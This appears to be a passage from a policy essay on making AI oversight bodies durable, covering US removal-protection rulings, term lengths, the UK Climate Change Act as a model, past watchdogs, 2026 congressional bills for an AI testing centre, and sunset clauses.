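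The ruling gave governors a right to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them before dismissal, but it didn't define "cause". The justices wanted a "substantial threshold" that depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the job. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the general rule in *Slaughter*. Only Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh joined both majorities. Political scientists at Good Authority, in *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, struggle to find a constitutional reason for the exception and describe the protection as precarious.

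Trump has continued to use the process the Court left open. Roberts wrote in a footnote that nothing stopped the president from "trying again" with proper notice, according to The Journal's *Trump administration moves ahead with efforts to fire Federal Reserve governor*. Axios' *Fed governor Lisa Cook* (2026) reported that the White House sent Cook a letter in August 2026 and that her lawyers replied that the errors were inadvertent. In October, Trump set up a committee to investigate Cook and ordered a White House hearing for 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026).

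Even so, the protection has had a practical effect. Cook was still a governor more than a year after the first dismissal, whereas Slaughter was out of office for most of the lawsuit because the Supreme Court suspended the order that had reinstated her.

### What an American AI agency could still have

An agency that licensed AI models, wrote binding rules for developers or fined them would exercise executive power as the Court uses the term. Congress could still give its leaders fourteen-year terms, but the president could dismiss them at any time. The Federal Reserve's exception wouldn't apply, because the founders left no tradition of independent AI regulation.

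Congress has a better case for protecting the head of a body that only tests models with their developers' agreement and publishes the results. The Supreme Court left open whether Congress can protect officials who exercise no executive power, and a body whose reports bind nobody arguably exercises none. That argument is untested, and it would be weaker if Congress made the tests compulsory. Congress could also place the work in the legislative branch. The president can't dismiss the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office and serves a fifteen-year term. But the Court ruled in 1986 that Congress can't give such an official the job of enforcing laws, so an auditor of AI models there could publish findings but couldn't regulate developers.

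The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes other tools that don't depend on removal protection. Congress could require a *quorum*, a minimum number of members present, before an agency acts. It could also require more than a bare majority of votes, or require Senate approval for officials who don't need it now.

These tools must account for the president's new power to dismiss commissioners. Suppose a five-member AI commission needs a four-fifths vote to weaken a safety standard. If the rule counts only members in office, a president can dismiss two members and the remaining three can weaken the standard by a unanimous vote. If the rule counts all five seats, the change still needs four votes, so the remaining three can't make it.

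That paralysis can help or harm, depending on whether developers need the commission's approval to release a model. If they do, a commission without a quorum blocks every new model, which would pressure the president to fill the seats. If they may release a model unless the commission objects, a commission without a quorum provides no oversight.

A long term also has some effect without protection from dismissal. Since 1976, the director of the FBI has had a ten-year term, but the US president can fire the director at any time. The six directors from William Webster to Christopher Wray served between seven and eight years on average, though only Robert Mueller completed ten. Presidents fired two of them and faced political backlash, particularly over James Comey in 2017. An AI institute has much less public standing than the FBI, so its director would probably be easier to fire.

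*Slaughter* also left it unclear how far lower-ranking officers are protected from dismissal, and the Congressional Research Service suggests the same is true of the civil service. The career deputy who should preserve an institute's knowledge may therefore have less protection in 2029 than in 2024.

### Terms in Europe and Britain

Members of the EU's AI bodies serve short terms. Each member state sends one representative to the AI Board, which coordinates how national authorities apply the AI Act. The scientific panel advises the Commission on general-purpose models and can warn it of a systemic risk.

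| Post | Term | Renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Representative on the EU AI Board | 3 years | Once |
| Member of the EU's scientific panel on AI | 2 years | Possible |
| Member of the European Central Bank's executive board | 8 years | None |
| Governor of the Bank of England | 8 years | None |
| Outside member of the Bank of England's interest-rate committee | 3 years | Once |
| Director of the UK AI Security Institute | No term in law | Not applicable |

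The AI Board doesn't need long terms to be stable. Its 27 members answer to 27 governments with elections in different years, so no single election can change the majority. The scientific panel is more vulnerable to sudden turnover, because the Commission appoints all its members and could let the terms of a whole group expire together, as may happen to the UN panel in 2029.

European law protects some officials more firmly than American law now does. Only the EU's Court of Justice can remove a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, at the request of the bank's own governing bodies. In 2019 the court annulled Latvia's suspension of its central bank governor, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, because Latvia hadn't supplied enough evidence of the alleged corruption.

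In an earlier case, Hungary ended its data protection commissioner's six-year term early by abolishing the office and creating a new authority. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that this broke EU law, because a government could otherwise easily avoid any fixed term by reorganising the office. The AI Act requires national AI authorities to act independently but, unlike EU data protection law, doesn't set a minimum term for their heads. Drafters should state that the holder keeps the post, or its equivalent, if the government renames or merges the body, as has happened to both the British and American institutes.

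Britain relies more on convention to protect regulators from dismissal. In January 2025 the government pushed out Marcus Bokkerink, the chair of the competition regulator, less than halfway through his five-year term because it wanted more emphasis on growth. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in Britain, replaced him on an interim basis. The case suggests that a fixed term gives British regulators little protection when ministers want a different policy.

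### The case against long terms

Longer protection from dismissal also shields officials who are wrong or lazy. Voters can't remove them, and officials with non-renewable terms don't even have to earn reappointment. Roberts made the democratic version of this argument in *Slaughter*, saying that officials answer to the president, and the president answers to the people. The three dissenting justices replied that Congress, which voters also elect, had chosen independence for good reasons for more than a century. Neither argument fully settles the matter for AI, where decisions might affect everyone's safety and a mistake in either direction could do serious harm.

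Central banks partly make up for weak accountability by publishing a target. An AI board that was just as insulated but had no target would have to explain far less to the public. Regular hearings and published reasons would help, but legislators often know too little about AI to challenge an expert's answer.

Long terms may also bring officials closer to the industry they regulate. Timothy Besley and Stephen Coate (2003) compared American states that elected their utility regulators with states that appointed them, and found lower electricity prices in the states that held elections. Insulation from voters seems to have favoured the companies, though the study didn't test length of service. Short terms carry a similar risk, because an official who will need a job in two years may hesitate to offend the AI companies that could provide one. Banning officials from working for those companies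 for a year or two after they leave office reduces this risk, but it also puts off good candidates.

As a compromise, an AI institute could move evaluators between developers every few years but keep them on its staff. It would lose less knowledge this way than through short contracts. American law similarly requires the lead partner on a company's audit to hand over after five years but lets the audit firm stay.

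Expertise in AI also goes out of date quickly. Someone who joined a board in late 2012, shortly after a neural network called AlexNet made a large advance in image recognition, would only now be finishing a fourteen-year term. That term would have begun before the invention of the *transformer*, the design behind today's language models. Economists appointed to a central bank in 2012 have also had surprises, but they still study prices, wages and interest rates. An AI board could give its members research time or rely on younger staff, though members who depend on staff for technical judgement add little expertise of their own.

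### Which posts should have long terms

The official who publishes the measurements is the best candidate for a long term. A single, nonrenewable term of seven to ten years would be long enough to build the series of comparable figures needed to track a slowly growing risk. The official would need protection from dismissal except for serious misconduct, and then only after notice and a hearing. If the official had no power over companies, American courts might uphold this protection, and a bad appointment would do limited harm because outside researchers could check the figures.

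A board that sets testing standards could have five members with staggered seven-year terms if it reviews the standards every year. In theory, seven years is just long enough for a majority to outlast one presidential term, though probably not in practice. If its standards bind companies, an American board can't count on protection from dismissal and should rely on voting rules and Senate approval.

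Scientific advisers need shorter terms of two or three years, renewable once and staggered, because their value lies in current knowledge and they can return to research afterwards. The director of a testing institute should have a term of intermediate length. A five-year term starting in the middle of a presidency would keep the director and the president from leaving office at the same time. The career deputy should have no fixed term.

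A minister or president who can lose office over the decision should keep the power to stop a company from releasing a model, or to lift such a ban. People disagree about how much growth to give up for safety, and no one should settle that question for fourteen years because of a single appointment. An official protected from dismissal can still make the choice harder to hide by publishing the test results before the minister or president decides.

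## Writing a commitment into law, with a watchdog and a review date

Publishing a test result doesn't oblige a minister to act on it or reply, but a law can at least require a reply. The best-known design, used in Britain's Climate Change Act 2008, gives ministers a lasting duty, breaks it into targets that fall due every few years, and creates a *watchdog body*, an independent body that reports publicly on whether a government is keeping a commitment. Climate change resembles the slower AI risks because the harm builds up over decades while the cost of preventing it comes early.

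### How the Climate Change Act works

The Act gives a minister, the Secretary of State, a legal duty to cut the UK's net greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. The target was originally 80% below the 1990 level, and Parliament raised it to 100%, or *net zero*, in 2019. No minister expects to be in office in 2050, so the Act divides the period into five-year *carbon budgets*, each of which caps total emissions. The government has to set each budget about twelve years before it starts, so Parliament approved the budget for 2033 to 2037 in June 2021. British general elections are never much more than five years apart, so at least two will fall between a budget's approval and its start. Ministers therefore set limits for their successors while working within limits they inherited.

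The Climate Change Committee, which has a chair, five to eight other members and a permanent staff, recommends the level of each budget. A government can choose a different level if it publishes its reasons. The committee reports to Parliament on progress by the end of each June, and the government must respond by 15 October. The committee's influence comes from ministers having to answer it in public by a set date, since it can't fine anyone or block a policy.

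A government can loosen a budget only if the circumstances behind it have changed significantly, and it must ask the committee for advice first. In 2011 the Treasury, under George Osborne, worried that the budget for 2023 to 2027 would hurt industry, and the coalition government accepted it on condition of a review in 2014. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser budget, and the government kept it unchanged.

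Campaigners can also take ministers to court. The High Court ruled in 2022 that the government's net zero strategy didn't explain well enough how its policies would meet the carbon budgets, and in 2024 it found the replacement plan unlawful too. Ministers had to write a new plan each time. A court can enforce the duty to plan, but it can't carry out the policies.

### What the Act has changed

Alina Averchenkova, Sam Fankhauser and Jared Finnegan published two studies of the Act in 2021. For *The impact of strategic climate legislation*, they interviewed people who had worked with the Act during its first decade. The interviewees credited it with steadier policy and a better-informed debate, and thought it had mattered most in electricity generation, where emissions fell fastest. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* examined how members of Parliament used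 the committee's work. Members of different parties treated it as a trusted source and often quoted it to press ministers for more action.

Both studies examine process, and neither can establish what emissions would have been without the Act. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, but the financial crisis helped it meet the first and the pandemic helped it meet the third. EU pollution rules and a tax on carbon from power stations were major reasons the coal plants closed.

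The Act has been weaker at making governments act on time. In 2024 the committee found credible plans for only about a third of the cuts needed to meet the country's 2030 target. Governments can also neglect the watchdog. After Lord Deben stepped down as chair in 2023, the committee had only an interim chair, Piers Forster, for two years. The law sets a deadline for the government's annual reply but none for appointing a chair.

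### The promise to repeal it

Only a handful of MPs voted against the Act in 2008, and Theresa May's Conservative government later adopted the net zero target. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if the party won the next election. May called the promise a "catastrophic mistake", and the Confederation of British Industry also objected. Reform UK, a rival party on the right, also wants to abandon net zero.

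The pledge hasn't changed the law, because the Conservatives have been out of office since July 2024 and the next general election isn't due until the summer of 2029. But an ordinary majority in the House of Commons could repeal the Act, because no British parliament can bind the next one. The pledge may already be doing some damage, since a company planning a wind farm or a steelworks has to consider that the budgets for the 2030s could disappear.

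The Act lasted through six changes of prime minister and two changes of ruling party between 2008 and 2024. During that time the main parties agreed on its goal, and their temptation was mainly to delay the work. The Act offers much less protection against a party that has dropped the goal. Even then, repeal requires a bill, a debate and a recorded vote, whereas the ministers who promised AI risk thresholds in Seoul could let the promise lapse without telling anyone.

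### Watchdogs that closed and watchdogs that lasted

Several countries have set up bodies to speak for people who can't yet vote. The philosopher John, in *Representing future generations*, notes that later governments have often abolished these bodies.

| Body | What it could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Israel's Commissioner for Future Generations, 2001 | Demand information and ask for time to comment on bills | Parliament named no successor in 2006 and abolished the post in 2010 |
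| Hungary's ombudsman for future generations, 2008 | Investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage | A new constitution reduced the post to a deputy's in 2012 |
| US Office of Technology Assessment, 1972 | Write reports for Congress | Congress stopped its funding in 1995 |
| Wales's Future Generations Commissioner, 2016 | Make recommendations that public bodies must answer | Still working |
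| Finland's Committee for the Future, 1993 | Debate long-term questions and reply to a government report | Permanent since 2000 |

The Israeli and Hungarian offices could both obstruct decisions. Shlomo Shoham, the only person to hold the Israeli post, could delay a bill by asking for time to study it, and members of parliament complained about interference and cost. Hungary's first ombudsman, Sándor Fülöp, lost his post in the same reorganisation as the data protection commissioner but, unlike the commissioner, had no EU law to rely on.

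Having little power doesn't guarantee survival either. The Office of Technology Assessment only wrote reports, about 750 of them, and its board had equal numbers from both parties. John recommends research institutes for future generations partly because they are cheap and fairly nonpartisan. The office was both, at roughly $22 million a year, but it closed after Republicans won Congress and wanted to show that they could cut Congress's own spending. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bruce Bimber explains how the office stayed neutral to satisfy members of both parties. That neutrality also left it with few people who would fight for it.

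Congress never repealed the law that created the office, but the office has no money for staff. Similarly, the Israeli parliament left its commissioner's post vacant for four years before abolishing it. Both bodies needed politicians to act, by passing a yearly budget or making an appointment, and stopped working when the politicians did not.

Finland's committee needs no such step. It is one of parliament's standing committees, so members of the main parties fill its 17 seats after every election, and all of those parties would lose seats if it were abolished. It has lasted through many changes of coalition, though governments have little reason to attack a body that mostly debates.

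The Welsh commissioner is a closer model for AI because the role involves making demands on the government. Each commissioner serves a single seven-year term. Public bodies must publish a response to the commissioner's recommendations and explain any decision not to follow them. The commissioner also publishes a major report about a year before each Welsh election, when parties are writing their manifestos. However, Labour led every Welsh government from the 2015 founding law until the May 2026 election, so the commissioner did not face a new ruling party in the office's first ten years.

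The bodies that lasted all had either a legal right to an answer or members with a personal stake in keeping them, and none could stop a decision by itself. But six bodies, counting the British climate committee, are too few to prove a rule.

### Three American bills

In 2026 members of Congress proposed three ways to write the US institute for testing AI models into law. The narrowest is H.R. 9363, which the House Science Committee debated as its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The broadest is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. The third is the U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), from Republican Todd Young and Democrat Maria Cantwell.

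| | H.R. 9363 | Great American AI Act | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the centre | $20 million a year, 2027 to 2032 | $100 million a year, 2027 to 2029, plus fees | No sum |
| Director | Commerce Department appoints, no term | Commerce secretary appoints, no term | No separate director or term |
| Power over companies | None | Licenses their auditors and refers breaches to the attorney general | No new enforcement power |
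| Publishing results | Optional | Must publish periodic summaries of audits | Optional, without identifying details |
| End date | 5 years after enactment | 3 years after enactment | None |
| Stage by summer 2026 | Through committee, 29–0 | Draft for comment | In committee since February |

The Senate bill is the most durable on paper because it has no end date, but it does the least. It gives the centre the mission of helping companies and agencies develop voluntary practices, and specifies no amount of funding. Its supporters know that money is the problem. In the Office of Senator Todd Young's *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), a set of endorsements, a software industry association contrasts the centre with its better-funded British counterpart.

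The Great American draft comes closest to the British climate model. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework within a year, follow it, review it annually and justify any significant change within 30 days. Independent auditors would check their compliance, and a breach could cost up to $1 million a day. The centre could also charge fees to auditors and large developers and spend them without a yearly vote in Congress, which would protect it from losing its funding as the Office of Technology Assessment did. But it would come to rely on money from the companies it oversees.

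Obernolte planned to make the centre's work permanent, MeriTalk reported before the draft came out, but the draft ends the centre after three years. That end date is in the section on the centre, while the developers' duties are in another section, so drafters should check that a lapse wouldn't leave companies reporting to a director whose post no longer exists.

None of this is close to becoming law. Obernolte and Trahan released their draft to collect comments before introducing a bill, according to FedScoop. The Sentinel's *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework* (2026) reported in August that no federal AI framework had left committee. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

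The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed dies with it. Bills for such a centre have died this way before. Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space, and Technology Committee* describes a similar one that the same committee approved in the previous Congress, and Young and Cantwell's bill is also a reintroduction. Democrats take over the majority in January, and Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, reports that an industry coalition is already lobbying them. Both parties back the centre, so the bills have a fair chance of returning, but the two-year term of Congress has already delayed the centre at least once.

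### What the House bill would have prevented

H.R. 9363 has the best record of votes. If it had been law at the start of 2026, the commerce secretary would have had to keep a centre with a fixed name and a list of duties, and abolishing it would have taken an act of Congress. The director would have had the right to join White House discussions of AI policy and to send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

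But the secretary could still have replaced the director three times, since the bill sets no term and no grounds for dismissal. The bill also doesn't forbid the White House to supervise the staff. Above all, it wouldn't have kept the public reports going, because it provides only that the director "may" publish evaluations, so an instruction to stop would have been lawful. It also requires the centre to get a company's consent before publishing information the company provided, and a developer could argue that this covers test results for a model it had submitted.

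The centre's funding is also uncertain, because the bill only authorises $20 million a year and a separate yearly law has to provide the money. Roll Call reported that Obernolte told the committee "it is not possible right now to know exactly how much money" the centre needs. The committee kept a limit of 15 on the specialists the centre could hire at higher salaries.

The bill has no interim targets and no watchdog. The Commerce Department controls the centre and would also assess it, reporting yearly to two committees of Congress on the centre's budget and goals. In September, according to ABC News, Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact outside the bill, and the administration hasn't said how it will check what they do.

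### When a fixed rule protects a mistake

The main argument against writing a commitment into law is that AI changes too quickly for anyone to get the rule right. A law that is hard to change protects a bad rule as well as a good one. Legislators in 2027 will base the rule on models that will be obsolete by the first review. By then, companies will have built compliance departments around the rule and auditors will earn their living from it, so both will have reasons to defend it long after it has stopped reducing any risk. The public may also feel protected when it isn't.

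This has happened with simpler technology. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive that caused cancer in animals, whatever the dose. Chemists then learned to detect far smaller traces, and the clause began to forbid pesticide residues that posed almost no danger. Regulators tried to exempt trivial amounts, but a court stopped them in 1992, and Congress did not remove pesticides from the rule until 1996.

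The threshold in the Great American draft could err in the opposite direction, by covering too little. The draft defines a *frontier model* as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023. If that continued, a capability that needed 10²⁶ calculations at the start would need about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, some 23 times fewer. Dangerous models could then fall outside the law even though its text hadn't changed. The draft would also override many state laws on AI, so states would have less room to try something better.

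Lists of dangers go out of date too. The text of H.R. 9363 dated 22 June named attacks such as model tampering and theft, along with cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. It didn't mention AI systems that do AI research by themselves. Three days later, the House Science Committee amended the bill to add that subject and standards for AI agents. Even the amended list is unlikely to stay adequate for five years.

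This is a strong objection to writing measures into a statute. It is weaker against a duty such as testing the most capable models and publishing the results, because it is hard to imagine an advance in AI that would make it better not to know them. The objection also applies to having no law, because the rules in force are then whatever the current administration and the companies prefer, and those can also be mistaken for years.

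### What end dates do

One answer is a *sunset clause*, a provision that ends a law or body on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) defends such clauses, arguing that lawmakers learn from the first period and can easily correct mistakes. But Rebecca Kysar's *Lasting Legislation* (2011) points out that lobbyists get a new chance to extract favours each time a law comes up for renewal.

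Sunset laws have a mixed record. Richard Kearney's 1990 survey, *Sunset*, found that 36 American states had adopted them for their agencies, mostly in the late 1970s, and that a dozen had since repealed or suspended them. Reviews took a lot of legislators' time and closed few important agencies. Texas kept its system, which works partly because a permanent commission with its own staff studies each agency before the vote. Even there, a dispute in 2017 over which toilets transgender people could use blocked the bill to renew the state medical board, and the governor had to call a special session.

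Congress has often renewed expiring laws without correcting them much. After the attacks of September 2001 it gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 when the parties couldn't agree. Laws can also lapse when nobody wants them to. A 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, when the government shut down over an unrelated budget dispute. The Great American draft would renew it.

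A sunset clause means that supporters of a law must win a second vote to keep it, instead of opponents having to win a vote to repeal it. If Congress passed the Great American draft in mid-2027, the centre would end in mid-2030. A president who took office in January 2029 and disliked it could let it lapse by vetoing its renewal, unless two-thirds of both chambers voted to override the veto. Under H.R. 9363 the end date would be mid-2032, during a presidential campaign. The closures of the Israeli and American watchdogs suggest that a law should not let a watchdog close just because politicians do nothing.

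An expired authorisation of money matters much less than an expired section of law, because Congress can still fund the activity. In 2024 it provided more than $500 billion for activities whose authorisations had run out, according to the Congressional Budget Office. H.R. 9363 has both kinds of date, and the one that terminates the whole section is the greater concern.

Scheduled review without automatic expiry has a longer record. The US Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency to set limits that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", and to review them every five years with advice from independent scientists. Under that same duty, the agency first regulated all airborne dust, moved to particles small enough to inhale in 1987, and added a limit for the finest and most harmful ones in 1997. Reviews were often years late, and campaigners had to sue to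 get them, but the old limits stayed in force in the meantime.

### When a hostile government inherits the system

Durable rules may also work well for the wrong people. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models what happens when one government builds a system of standard checks and a successor with other aims inherits it. The governments in the model use AI to make administrative decisions, such as who gets a benefit or which firm to inspect. To make those decisions defensible, officials write fixed criteria, keep records and run the same checks each time. This exposes open lawbreaking. But because the checks stay the same, later insiders can submit a decision, see whether it passes, reword it and try again until they find an abuse that satisfies every rule.

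In the model, the chance that a successor bent on abuse succeeds is

F = F₀ + (1 − F₀)(1 − e^(−μ)), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F₀ is the chance of success by openly breaking the rules. The second part is the chance of success while appearing to follow them. It depends on μ, which rises with the scale of the system (x), how standardised it is (s), and how easily insiders can experiment (η). The term μ₀ is the danger that exists before any standardisation.

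Suppose μ₀ is zero and ηx is 0.2. With no standard rules (s = 0), suppose open abuse succeeds 40% of the time, so F is 40%. With moderate rules (s = 1), open abuse falls to 10% and quiet abuse rises to 18%, so F drops to 26%. With twice as much standardisation (s = 2), open abuse falls to 5% but quiet abuse reaches 33%, so F climbs to 36% and the second round of rules undoes most of the gain from the first. These numbers are invented, and Peterson's result is theoretical, with no data behind it. The result also weakens if clearer rules shrink the grey area that insiders exploit.

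Some of this applies to AI safety law. If a future government wants a favoured company's model to pass the centre's tests, and the tests are fixed and can be repeated without limit, officials can adjust the settings until the model passes, and the published result will look normal. A government could also turn the centre against a company it dislikes. H.R. 9363 lets the director evaluate "any relevant artificial intelligence system", and the administration's quarrel with Anthropic shows that a government may single out one developer. As a useful safeguard, the bill bars any government from regulating a company's related activity with information the company gave the centre.

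Peterson's remedies are to limit how often insiders can try, separate the people who review a decision from those who carry it out, and make results quick to challenge, rather than have governments keep fewer records. For a testing centre, that would mean publishing the number of attempts along with the result and letting the watchdog keep some test questions secret from the centre's political superiors.

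### A duty that stays and measures that change

The Climate Change Act and the Clean Air Act both set a duty but leave open how to meet it, and an AI law could do the same. Its central sentence might require the centre to test every covered model it can get access to, publish a summary within 60 days, and list any covered model it couldn't test. Because testing is voluntary, the list would matter, putting the same kind of pressure on developers as METR's list of companies without a safety framework.

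Climate targets can be set in tonnes of carbon, but AI risk has no such unit, so the interim targets would have to measure the centre's work. Suppose the target for 2028 and 2029 is to test 80% of covered models before release. If developers release 25 such models in those two years and the centre tests 18, coverage is 72%, two models short of the target. The director would have to explain why, perhaps because two companies refused access. Twelve years' notice would be far too long in this field, but the targets should extend past the next change of administration. If the centre had to set its target for 2030 and 2031 by the end of 2027, the president who takes office in January 2029 would inherit it.

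| Part of the system | Who decides | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test, publish and name gaps | Congress | New law |
| Coverage targets | Centre, at least two years ahead | Only with the watchdog's advice and published reasons |
| Which models count as covered | Centre | Review every six months, old definition stays until replaced |
| List of dangers to test for | Centre | Additions at once, removals after 90 days' notice |
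| Each individual test | Technical staff | Expires after 18 months unless staff show it still works |

In this design, the tests have end dates because they become outdated, but the duty does not expire. H.R. 9363 already contains part of this, since the director would define "covered" systems within 180 days and update the definition as needed. Treating additions and removals differently does favour caution. An unnecessary test might stay in use three months too long, which would take up some staff time, but a government that wanted to stop looking for a danger would have to announce it first.

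Tests can be shallow even when the coverage figure is high, so the watchdog should repeat a few of them each year. In the United States, the Comptroller General's office could do this, as it is part of the legislative branch and the president cannot dismiss its head. The centre would have to reply to the watchdog's yearly report by a fixed date, as British ministers reply to the climate committee.

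None of these changes requires power over companies, so they could be added to H.R. 9363 without affecting its ban on regulation. The most important change would replace "may" with "shall" in the publication clause and make clear that a company's right to secrecy covers its own documents but not the centre's findings. The bill would also need to replace the five-year termination with a watchdog review and a guaranteed vote in both chambers. The centre would continue if the vote did not produce a new law. The best time for that vote would be autumn 2030 or later, when a new president's officials have had time to learn what the centre does.
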